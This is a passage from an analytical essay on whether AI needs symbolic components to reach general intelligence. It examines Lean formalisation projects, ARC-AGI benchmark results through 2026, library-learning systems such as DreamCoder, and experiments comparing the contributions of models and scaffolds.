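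The hybrid needed less help from people than earlier planners did. Nobody had to write down the puzzle's rules, because a logic solver worked out from demonstrations what each action requires and changes. But people had labelled the transitions in those demonstrations, and a user specified the start and goal of every test. Marcus concedes that the system is purpose-built and that he would prefer a general one that could "induce what is needed for the particular occasion".

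General-purpose models can already do some of this translation. When Duggan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the rules and pictures of the start and the goal, 84% of its plans were optimal and the other 16% were invalid. In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), general-purpose models kept a scene graph, a symbolic record of the objects and how they are arranged. A robot that relied on it completed the Tower of Hanoi from several starting positions. However, a table with a few coloured blocks is easy to describe.

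### Mathematics in Lean

The best evidence that AI can translate into symbols on a large scale comes from mathematics. In 2024, many of the automatic translations that AlphaProof practised on were inaccurate. Two years later, AI agents could translate some of the longest proofs in mathematics.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote it in 11 days. Mathematicians had begun their own project to formalise the theorem in Lean in 2024, with funding for five years. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports an even larger translation, of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed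 by the company's staff, formalised it in 24 days, or about 625 pages a day. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier had taken six years, until 2012, to formalise a single part of the classification, about 250 pages long.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that formal translation must be slow because experts have to do it by hand. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians have already tried to define every term exactly, and translating their work doesn't require identifying physical objects from camera images. Lean's shared library also contains many of the definitions that a new proof needs.

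Most importantly, Lean catches most errors in translating a proof. If an agent mistranslates a step, Lean will usually reject it, or the step will establish something the rest of the proof can't use. The agent can then try again without asking anyone. Lean can't check whether the theorem's statement and definitions were translated correctly, so people must check those themselves.

Checking the statement takes little work for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It takes more work for the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions. Even so, the part that people must check is tiny compared with the 15,000 pages of proof.

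### Software and household tasks

In ordinary software, the part that people must check is much larger. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, announced in 2009 that they had proved its code correct. The code was about 8,700 lines long, and the formal specification it had to match was about 4,900. The project took roughly 20 person-years, mostly for the proof. Agents like Axiom Math's should greatly reduce that labour. But someone still has to decide whether the 4,900 lines describe the system users want, because the proof shows only that the code matches them.

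Most programmers instead write tests, which check the program on a sample of cases. Tests take less work to write than a full specification, and AI agents can use them to correct their own work. But a program can pass every test and still be wrong, just as the network with reversed bits gets every XOR answer right.

For everyday tasks, the most encouraging results come from simulated homes. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model explores to find the few facts that matter to a task, then writes them and the goal into a problem file. A symbolic planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Depending on the model, the hybrid completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in another. A small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger model without one.

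This was in August 2026. Six months earlier, in the Tower of Hanoi study, a user had to describe the start and the goal. Now the vision-language model wrote that description itself, and for a wider variety of tasks. But a simulator makes the job easier, because every action has a fixed effect. Software can also check whether the final state meets the goal, while there is no such check for a request such as "make the flat nice for my parents".

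The evidence gives forecasters little reason to add decades for translation in general. AI can already put mathematical proofs into formal symbols faster than people can, and it describes simple scenes well. The main remaining difficulty is stating what counts as correct in work that has no agreed standard. Laboratories that train networks by trial and error face this too, because they need a way to score attempts. When no program can do the scoring, they have to rely on human judgement, as WebGPT's developers did. Most of the time spent on this problem would therefore be needed even if general AI required no symbols. That time counts as added delay only where a hybrid needs an exact written standard and a network could have learned from examples of good and bad work.

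## Testing the reply that learned abstraction is what is missing

Translating a problem into symbols works only if the right concepts already exist. For the exam timetable, people supplied the concept of a clash. Suppose the school finds that some pupils do badly even though none of their exams clash. Somebody may have to think of a new concept, such as a pair of exams that is too exhausting for one day, and work out which pairs it covers. A solver can apply the new rule but can't produce it. A sceptic can therefore accept that the symbolic parts are ready and that translation is manageable, and still argue that AI lacks learned abstraction, the ability to form a concept or reusable operation from experience and apply it to new cases.

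### Chollet's design for a hybrid

François Chollet turned this argument into a test, ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, each input might contain several shapes and each output only the largest.

In Patel's *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a podcast interview from June 2024, Chollet compares two ways of learning such a rule. Training a neural network uses computing power efficiently, because the error shows which way to adjust each weight. But it needs a great many examples, and the network generalises only to cases close to them. Program search instead tries combinations of operations, such as "find the shapes", "pick the largest" and "crop the grid", until one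 fits all the pairs. One or two examples can be enough, but the number of combinations explodes.

Chollet would build the system around program search and use neural networks to guide it. One network predicts which operation is most promising to add next, and another predicts whether a half-finished program is worth continuing. The system assembles a new program for each new situation from a large bank of building blocks, some of which are ordinary algorithms and others small networks. AlphaGo also uses networks to guide a search, but the rules of Go fix the possible moves. In Chollet's design, operations take the place of moves, and finding good ones is much of the problem.

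In 2024, programmers who used search on Chollet's puzzles typically wrote 100 to 200 basic operations by hand and combined them into long programs. Chollet thought LLMs, by contrast, had absorbed millions of program fragments from their training data but could combine them only in shallow ways. He expected the best results from an approach between the two, with deeper search and building blocks learned from examples.

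### How DreamCoder builds a library

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis, Catherine Wong and colleagues published in 2021, shows how a system can learn its own building blocks. It starts with a few basic operations and a set of practice problems, and repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the problems, while a neural network suggests which operations to try.
2. It looks for pieces that recur in the successful programs and adds the most useful ones to its library as new operations.
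3. It trains the network on its past solutions and on "dreams", which are problems it makes up by running random programs from the library.

In one experiment with lists of numbers, DreamCoder built an operation that finds the largest number in a list, then used it to build another that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list with a short program that finds the largest number, the second largest, and so on. Ellis and colleagues estimated that the same program would need 32 calls if written with only the original operations, and that finding it by trying every possibility would take more than 10^72 years.

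A library can greatly shorten the search through every ten-step program in a language of 100 operations, which would otherwise take about three million years. Suppose the right program contains the same four-step piece twice. If that piece becomes the 101st operation, the program shrinks to four steps. There are 101^4, or about 104 million, programs of that length, and at the same speed the computer can try them all in under two minutes.

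DreamCoder's developers still had to choose the starting operations and supply suitable practice problems for each field. Later systems have reduced some of this work. Stitch (2023), by Matthew Bowers and colleagues, finds recurring pieces thousands of times faster than DreamCoder did. LILO, by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, has an LLM write the programs, uses Stitch to extract the common pieces, and then has the LLM name and describe them to make them easier to reuse. SOAR, which won a paper award in the 2025 ARC Prize contest, doesn't need a hand-built language. According to ARC Prize, it trains an LLM on the record of its own searches and solved up to 52% of the puzzles in the first ARC-AGI set.

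Eric Pang came closest to applying DreamCoder itself to Chollet's puzzles. In September 2025, he had the LLM Grok 4 write programs to solve the puzzles and kept the promising programs in a library to use on later ones. His system scored 77% on the first ARC-AGI set and 26% on the second, both among the best results at the time. Library learning therefore works, but by 2025 the most successful versions relied on an LLM to write the programs.

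### The disagreement of June 2024

Patel told Chollet about friends who expected AGI within a couple of years. They agreed that larger networks would not be enough, but thought it "relatively straightforward" to add deliberate reasoning to them. They proposed having a model reason step by step and rewarding the reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet replied that this was an empirical question, but he guessed that "this whole System 2 architecture is the hard part". System 2 is psychologists' name for slow, deliberate thought. He said that making the network's memory larger was easy because it only took more data.

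Their disagreement was about timing, so later events are a fair test of it. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% on his puzzles within a year. Mike Knoop, who launched the ARC Prize with him, expected the puzzles to take years. Chollet also told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to a task unlike anything in its training data.

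### The first test and o3

Chollet published the first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC Prize reports in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The best program in a 2020 contest scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third test, reports that the winning score had risen to 53.5% by late 2024, mainly because teams trained their networks a little further on each new puzzle.

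In December 2024, six months after the interview, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. ARC Prize first put the cost at about $20 per puzzle and later raised its estimate to $200. With 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 87.5%. OpenAI had included some of the public practice puzzles in its training data, but the test puzzles were private.

In his post *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet called the result a surprising and important advance in adapting to new tasks. He suggested that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, much as AlphaGo searches through moves, and that a second model rated how promising they were. If so, o3 was a form of the guided program search he had proposed, except that its "programs" were instructions in ordinary language, which no interpreter can run and check.

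He was guessing, since OpenAI had not published o3's design. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, described o3's predecessor, o1, as "just" an LLM trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and said that o3 came from more of the same training. If so, OpenAI had essentially followed the recipe of Patel's friends. The high-scoring version also sampled 1,024 answers per puzzle, which is a simple kind of search, but this did not require a new symbolic engine.

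Patel's friends were right about how long it would take, but "straightforward" may be the wrong word, because OpenAI had been working on the method before the interview, in internal projects called Q* and Strawberry. Chollet was right that larger networks alone would not solve his puzzles. ARC Prize notes that even in March 2026, the newest LLMs did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they could not reason before answering.

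### The second test

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but requires more steps of reasoning. A person needs about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first set. Chollet had predicted that the new puzzles might keep o3's score below 30% even with a lot of computing. The version of o3 that scored 75.7% on the first set scored about 4% on the second.

Systems overcame this barrier much faster than the first. By the end of 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%. A small company, Poetiq, raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% with a scaffold that had the model propose a solution, test it on the puzzle's examples and revise it, a procedure ARC Prize calls a refinement loop. The extra attempts raised the cost per puzzle from less than a dollar to about $30. By March 2026, The Decoder considered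 both sets effectively saturated and gave much of the credit to scaffolds.

The 2026 contest confirmed this under stricter conditions, since entries had to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

Some of these gains may reflect practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize reports that Gemini 3, given an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle as plain numbers, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Nothing in the prompt linked numbers to colours, so the model must have seen ARC-AGI data in training. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on them. The model may then recognise kinds of puzzle it has practised and have less need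 to form new concepts. Chollet warned Patel about this in 2024.

### The third test

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and designed it to be harder to practise for. It consists of 135 small video games, of which only 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones, so the player needs learned abstraction on a small scale, forming a concept in one level and reusing it in the next.

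Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. So each game can be solved by some people, but not everyone can solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

S = (h/a)²

with h/a capped at 1.15. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores only 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

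Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. These scores understate how well the models played. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using three times as many actions as a person, would score 1/9 × 1/15, or about 0.7%. But the models were clearly far behind people, who could finish whole games.

The table shows the scores on private games since then. The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The provider's version also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the history when it gets too long. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 come from Pixel Magazine, and the December scores come from Faisal.

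| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard scaffold | Provider's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| By September | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
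| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

With the provider's scaffold, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games. But Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt.

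### Why the earlier models failed

ARC Prize records every move and the model's reasoning, so researchers can see where an attempt went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded games and reports that the most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called cd82, the player must turn a container and then dip it in paint to copy a target picture. Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key turned the container and another applied the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan.

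Other failures came from applying old concepts where they didn't fit. The models mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 played a game about combinations of keys as if it were Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks.

Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 moves by acting on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake made no difference. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

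The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but moved on to others instead of building a plan on it.

These failures strongly support the sceptic's account of what was missing in the spring of 2026. The models had plenty of concepts, and in some cases the facts they needed, but they couldn't reliably form a new concept and keep using it. Connecting a solver would not have helped a model that misunderstood what a click did.

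### What different scaffolds added

Some of the apparent failures to learn, however, happened because the model had lost its earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI found that the standard scaffold discarded most of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of cd82, the paint game, when the scaffold kept that reasoning and compressed the history. No leading model had got past the first level under the standard conditions.

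Chollet accepted the comparison. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but considers general settings fair if any customer can use them.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in its headline. The scaffold raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, but it contained no knowledge of the games. Giving Sol the same two features only tripled its score, which would take it from 13.3% on the public games to about 40%, still far below Astra. A high score needed both a better model and a way for it to keep its reasoning.

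Astra's results at different reasoning settings also suggest that memory was the main difference between the two scaffolds. Under the standard scaffold, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Under the one that let it keep its reasoning state, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

Other scaffolds add a program interpreter. Researchers at Duke University let Claude Opus 4.6 run Python code to search the record of its moves. Its score rose from 0% to 97.1% in one game but stayed at 0% in another. ARC Prize concludes from such results that a scaffold built with some of the games in mind may work on those games and fail on others.

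A scaffold called Schema comes closer to Chollet's 2024 design. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The LLM writes the rules of each game as a program, the scaffold tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and the LLM revises it when a prediction is wrong. The system then plans its moves inside the program before making them in the game. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.35% without any change to the model's weights. Part of the gain came from playing games that scored below 80 a second time and keeping the better score. The public games are also easier than the private ones.

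### Added symbols or trained reasoning

Most of the leading models' progress comes from training networks to reason. From May to September 2026, OpenAI's scores under the standard scaffold rose from 0.43% to 7.8% and then to 62.7%. ARC Prize supplied no interpreter, solver or search program in any of these tests, though it warns that a company could run its own tools without outsiders seeing them. But on the first test too, LLMs failed without step-by-step reasoning and did well once developers had trained them to use it.

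Symbolic parts made a large difference to weaker models. Schema's results with Sol appeared in July, about two months before Astra reached a similar level without running code. In the 2026 contest, where entrants had to use small or compressed models, writing and running programs was a popular method. According to ARC Prize (2026), the leader at the halfway stage was a small LLM that played by writing Python. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards of the two contests. For the games, it keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. These files amount to a small DreamCoder-style library, though Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices, not to any single component.

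Purely symbolic search also does better than many people expected. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program without any neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53%, more than either did alone. But neural systems without a symbolic part did well too. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

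It is harder to say whether Astra counts as a purely neural success. Its symbolic shorthand is the kind of thing that neurosymbolic critics say AI needs, but Astra learned to write it in training. For a forecast, whether we call Astra purely neural matters less than the fact that nobody had to design a separate symbolic engine and attach it.

### What the record says about time

On the optimistic reading, AI systems beat each test sooner than critics expected, and faster than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months. In April 2026, ARC Prize still described ARC-AGI-3 as the only unsaturated test of its kind.

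These intervals exaggerate the acceleration. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years partly because few researchers paid attention to it before the million-dollar prize in 2024. By 2026, the largest companies were reporting their scores on these tests and had strong reasons to improve them. Outsiders also know little about how Astra works, as Marcus complained in September, so they can't rule out that it practised on similar games.

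On the sceptical reading, each new test revealed a gap that the previous one had missed. Forecasters could learn very little about the second set from o3's success on the first, and little about the third from success on the second. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth test for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", tasks that require a new idea and not just the use of a known one.

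The sceptical reading has some merit, because ARC-AGI-3 covers only a small part of learned abstraction. Its games have fixed rules, and people who finish one typically take about eight minutes. A model starts each game afresh and doesn't need to keep what it learned in the last one. No ARC-AGI test has measured anything like the learning of an accountant who joins a company, spends months forming ideas about how it works, and uses them for years.

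But the critics have had to name much more advanced abilities as the ones AI lacks. In April 2026, ARC Prize wrote that AI capable of paradigm-shifting innovation was "still well outside our reach". By December it was citing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced with Claude, as an example of what AI could do with problems people had already stated formally. Proving a famous conjecture is different from thinking of a new question, but it is much closer to invention than finding the largest shape in a grid.

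Chollet has shortened his forecast in response to this record. He first did so after early reasoning models met at least part of the condition he gave Patel, by adapting to puzzles they had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3*, which he helped to write, credits these models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems. When he shortened his forecast again in September 2026, he cited the speed of progress. He was right that larger networks alone were not enough, but he overestimated how long the missing part would take.

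Forecasters should allow for the fact that difficulty with learned abstraction may still delay general AI, especially if companies can't make models retain and build on what they learn over months of work. But progress so far has come mainly from training networks to reason, so any further delay would mostly be time needed to improve networks. The need for symbols would be the cause only if networks stopped improving at abstraction and a symbolic design, such as a lasting library of programs, turned out to be the only way forward.

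## Separating what symbolic parts contribute from what better networks contribute

Most of the progress on the ARC-AGI tests came from better networks, but Marcus thinks symbolic parts produced the progress elsewhere. If he is right, companies are already using those parts, so the neurosymbolic critique may be correct even though most of the delay it implies is over. If networks have improved without symbolic parts, general AI may not need them at all. The critique implies a long further delay only if today's symbolic parts are too shallow and a deeper hybrid would succeed where better networks fail.

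### Marcus's two claims of vindication

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that specialists in hundreds of disciplines wrote to test AI. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that when the exam launched in early 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%, while human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched its model Grok 4 with a graph of scores on this exam. Without tools, the model's scores levelled off as computing power increased; its scores with tools were much higher. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus took the lower scores as a sign that scaling alone was reaching its limits and the higher ones as proof that symbolic tools work, though he noted that the units on the graph's horizontal axis were unclear.

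Grok 4 by itself scored 24.5% on a leaderboard that University of Sydney (2026) cites. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 44.4% for a stronger version, Grok 4 Heavy. Heavy used tools, but it also ran several copies of the model at once and compared their answers, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the tools.

Marcus made his second claim in April 2026, about Claude Code, a scaffold that lets Anthropic's Claude read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported that Anthropic had accidentally released about 512,000 lines of the scaffold's code on 31 March. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." As evidence, he cited a file called print.ts, whose 3,167-line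 core he described as largely one big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points. In a post on X, he also counted "53 symbolic tools" and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

### What counts as symbolic

Critics replied that LLMs using tools was nothing new. OpenAI had published WebGPT, which used a browser, in 2021. In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an online discussion of the July essay, one participant wrote that if a Python interpreter counts, the big AI companies have been "winning" by Marcus's standard since 2022. Another answered that the essay's point was that the field's leaders had long dismissed the need for such tools. The second participant may be right about who deserves credit, but for a forecast, early adoption only means that more of the delay is already over.

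The code Marcus singled out is a bigger problem for his argument. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* gives the same figures for print.ts and lists some of the function's jobs: running the agent's main loop, handling interruptions, limiting the rate of requests, logging in to Amazon's cloud service and loading plugins. The article presents the function as an example of bad engineering, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic code "a mess". *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) locates the system's core in a different file, query.ts, which contains a 1,729-line loop that takes the user's request, runs the tools Claude calls and passes the results back.

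A count of lines of code leaves out the weights of the neural network, where Claude's knowledge of programming is stored. One such count seems to favour Marcus. gentic.news' *Claude Code Reverse-Engineered* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at University College London, who classified 98.4% of the code as operational infrastructure and only 1.6% as AI decision logic.

Marcus originally called for symbols that help a system reason about a problem. Code that retries a failed connection has variables and branches, but they concern the connection, not the bug the programmer wants to fix. If such code made a system a hybrid, so would the code that checks a user's password before a chatbot answers, and every commercial LLM would have been a hybrid from the start. Marcus's critique would then be true but irrelevant to when general AI will arrive.

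Claude Code's tools are better evidence for Marcus's position than print.ts is. When Claude runs a program's tests, an interpreter applies exact rules to the code Claude wrote, and the result can expose a mistake. The tools and the control code are therefore worth measuring separately.

### Changing one part at a time

A researcher can measure what a tool contributes by adding it while keeping the model fixed, and what a better network contributes by changing the model while keeping the tools or scaffold fixed.

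AI companies often report scores on Humanity's Last Exam both with and without tools. In the table below, the figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary; those for Claude Mythos 5 come from Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card*; and those for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. With tools, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam so that the model could not look up the answers.

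Scaffolds need a different kind of test. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two commercial scaffolds with two of METR's own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. Triframe has the model propose several actions at each step, rate them and carry out the best.

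In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real bugs in open-source software. The minimal scaffold could not retry after an error. The full scaffold compressed the model's history, had the model check each step, detected repeated actions and could go back to an earlier state.

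| Kept fixed | Changed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tools added | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8% to 64.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Tools added | Humanity's Last Exam | 59.0% to 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Tools added | Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7% to 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct to Claude Code | METR time horizon | No clear difference |
| GPT-5 | Triframe to Codex | METR time horizon | No clear difference |
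| Each of three similar models | Minimal to full scaffold | 100 SWE-bench tasks | Up 8.5 to 13 points |
| Each of three scaffolds | Worst to best of the three similar models | 100 SWE-bench tasks | Up 2.5 to 5 points |
| No tools | Grok 4 to Claude Mythos 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 24.5% to 59.0% |
| METR's own scaffolds, not always the same one | Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR time horizon | About 4 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes |

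### What tools added on the exam

Tools raised all three models' scores, as Marcus would expect. But Mythos 5 scored nearly 15 points more without tools than Grok 4 Heavy had scored with tools eleven months earlier, so the levelling off that Marcus saw in xAI's graph didn't last.

The strongest model also gained the least from tools, even as a share of the errors it made without them. Tools eliminated 30% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's errors, 18% of Mythos Preview's and 13% of Mythos 5's. Three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and the companies may have provided different tools. Still, the figures fit the idea that a better network can do by itself some of what a weaker one can do only with tools.

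Even these gains overstate what symbols contributed, because some of them presumably came from web search. Finding a fact on a web page makes up for missing knowledge, but it does not test whether a network can apply a rule to a new case, which is where Marcus said networks are weak.

Marcus would answer that the scores without tools aren't purely neural either. In his July essay, he argues that reasoning models use methods from symbolic AI when they try several solutions and combine the results, and that companies train them partly on data generated by symbolic programs. He may well be right, though outsiders can't easily check. But if these methods explain the improvement, then companies already use these symbolic parts too, so a forecaster has no reason to add years for them.

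### What scaffolds added

METR's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude Code is good because of its symbolic control code. To allow for chance in its choice of tasks, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its results. If two scaffolds are equally good, each should win in about half of the samples. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct, a very simple scaffold, in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

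The comparison is limited because people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. METR also thinks that a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might have done better. It did rule out too small a text budget as a problem for Claude Code, since quadrupling the budget barely changed the result. Repeating the test on newer models would be difficult. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a METR researcher says that Claude Opus 4.6 is already too capable for METR's tasks to measure accurately.

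METR's test shows that thousands of lines of extra control code added no measurable benefit. It is weak evidence about the value of an interpreter, because ReAct also let the model run programs and read their output. An agent could hardly do these tasks without an interpreter. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports a similar result. The largest agent has roughly a thousand times as much code as the smallest, but the sophistication of an agent's main loop "does not predict benchmark performance".

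Zhang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their experiment, the scaffold mattered more than the model. They also cite a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, on which Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. They argue that a scaffold determines what the model sees and how it recovers from errors, and that a better model can't make up for the lack of such feedback.

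However, the three models chosen were already close together on a leaderboard, so swapping one for another was unlikely to change the results much. With only two runs of 100 tasks for each combination, differences of a few points between models could also be due to chance.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, compared a wider range of models using public SWE-bench Verified results submitted between October 2023 and September 2026. Most models appeared in only one scaffold, so their effects could not be separated from the scaffold's. Bulut therefore analyzed a subset of 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold contained at least two models. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and how well the two worked together for the other 5%. These estimates are very uncertain, and plausible values for the scaffold's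 share range from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks on which many more models and scaffolds overlap, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

These results are compatible. A company choosing between this month's best models may gain more by improving its scaffold. Bulut's wider range is more informative for forecasting general AI, which depends on what raises performance over several years. METR's own figures show how much models can change. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released about 20 months after Claude 3 Opus, had a time horizon about 40 times as long. METR's range for the newer model is 75 to 350 minutes, and even the lower end is almost 19 times the four minutes that AI Engineer reports for the older one.

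Not all of a scaffold's contribution is symbolic, either. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on simulated customer service, and changing only the scaffold moved one model's success rate from 67% to 40%, a difference of four tasks out of fifteen. One of the scaffolds just gave the model worked examples. A helpful example in a prompt raises the score without adding a rule, search or verifier.

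### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

Mathematics has exact rules, so it should be the easiest place to show that symbolic parts are necessary. In 2024, AlphaProof relied on the Lean proof checker. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model took the olympiad under the same conditions as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet access. It solved five of the six problems in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded its proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for a gold medal, according to Scientific American. Google DeepMind's system also wrote its proofs in ordinary language and got the same score.

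A network without a proof checker outscored the previous year's hybrids, which got 28 points. This is good evidence that reasoning at this level doesn't require a separate symbolic engine. The network may still reason with symbols, since a written proof is full of them, but it learned to use them in training.

Later systems show that search can still help when no formal verifier is available. Clauday's *MaxProof* describes a method from the Chinese company MiniMax in which one model writes many candidate proofs, looks for errors in them, repairs them and ranks the results. The method scored 35 on the 2025 international olympiad problems and 36 on the 2026 US olympiad problems. BestHub's *100k‑Token Natural‑Language Reasoning Enables a 30B‑A3B Model to Reach Olympiad Gold Level* reports that SU-01, a fairly small model, also drafts, checks and revises its proofs entirely in ordinary language.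 It scored 35 on both contests, with full marks on a US problem on which the average human score was 0.01.

Ordinary software runs these cycles, so Marcus could call them neurosymbolic. But a neural network judges the proofs, and it can be wrong. MiniMax trained its checker especially to avoid accepting bad proofs, since a checker that accepts them would spoil every later step.

The approach also works outside contests. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simple ordinary-language pipeline built on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problems from mathematical research (*Can a Lightweight Automated AI Pipeline Solve Research-Level Mathematical Problems?*).

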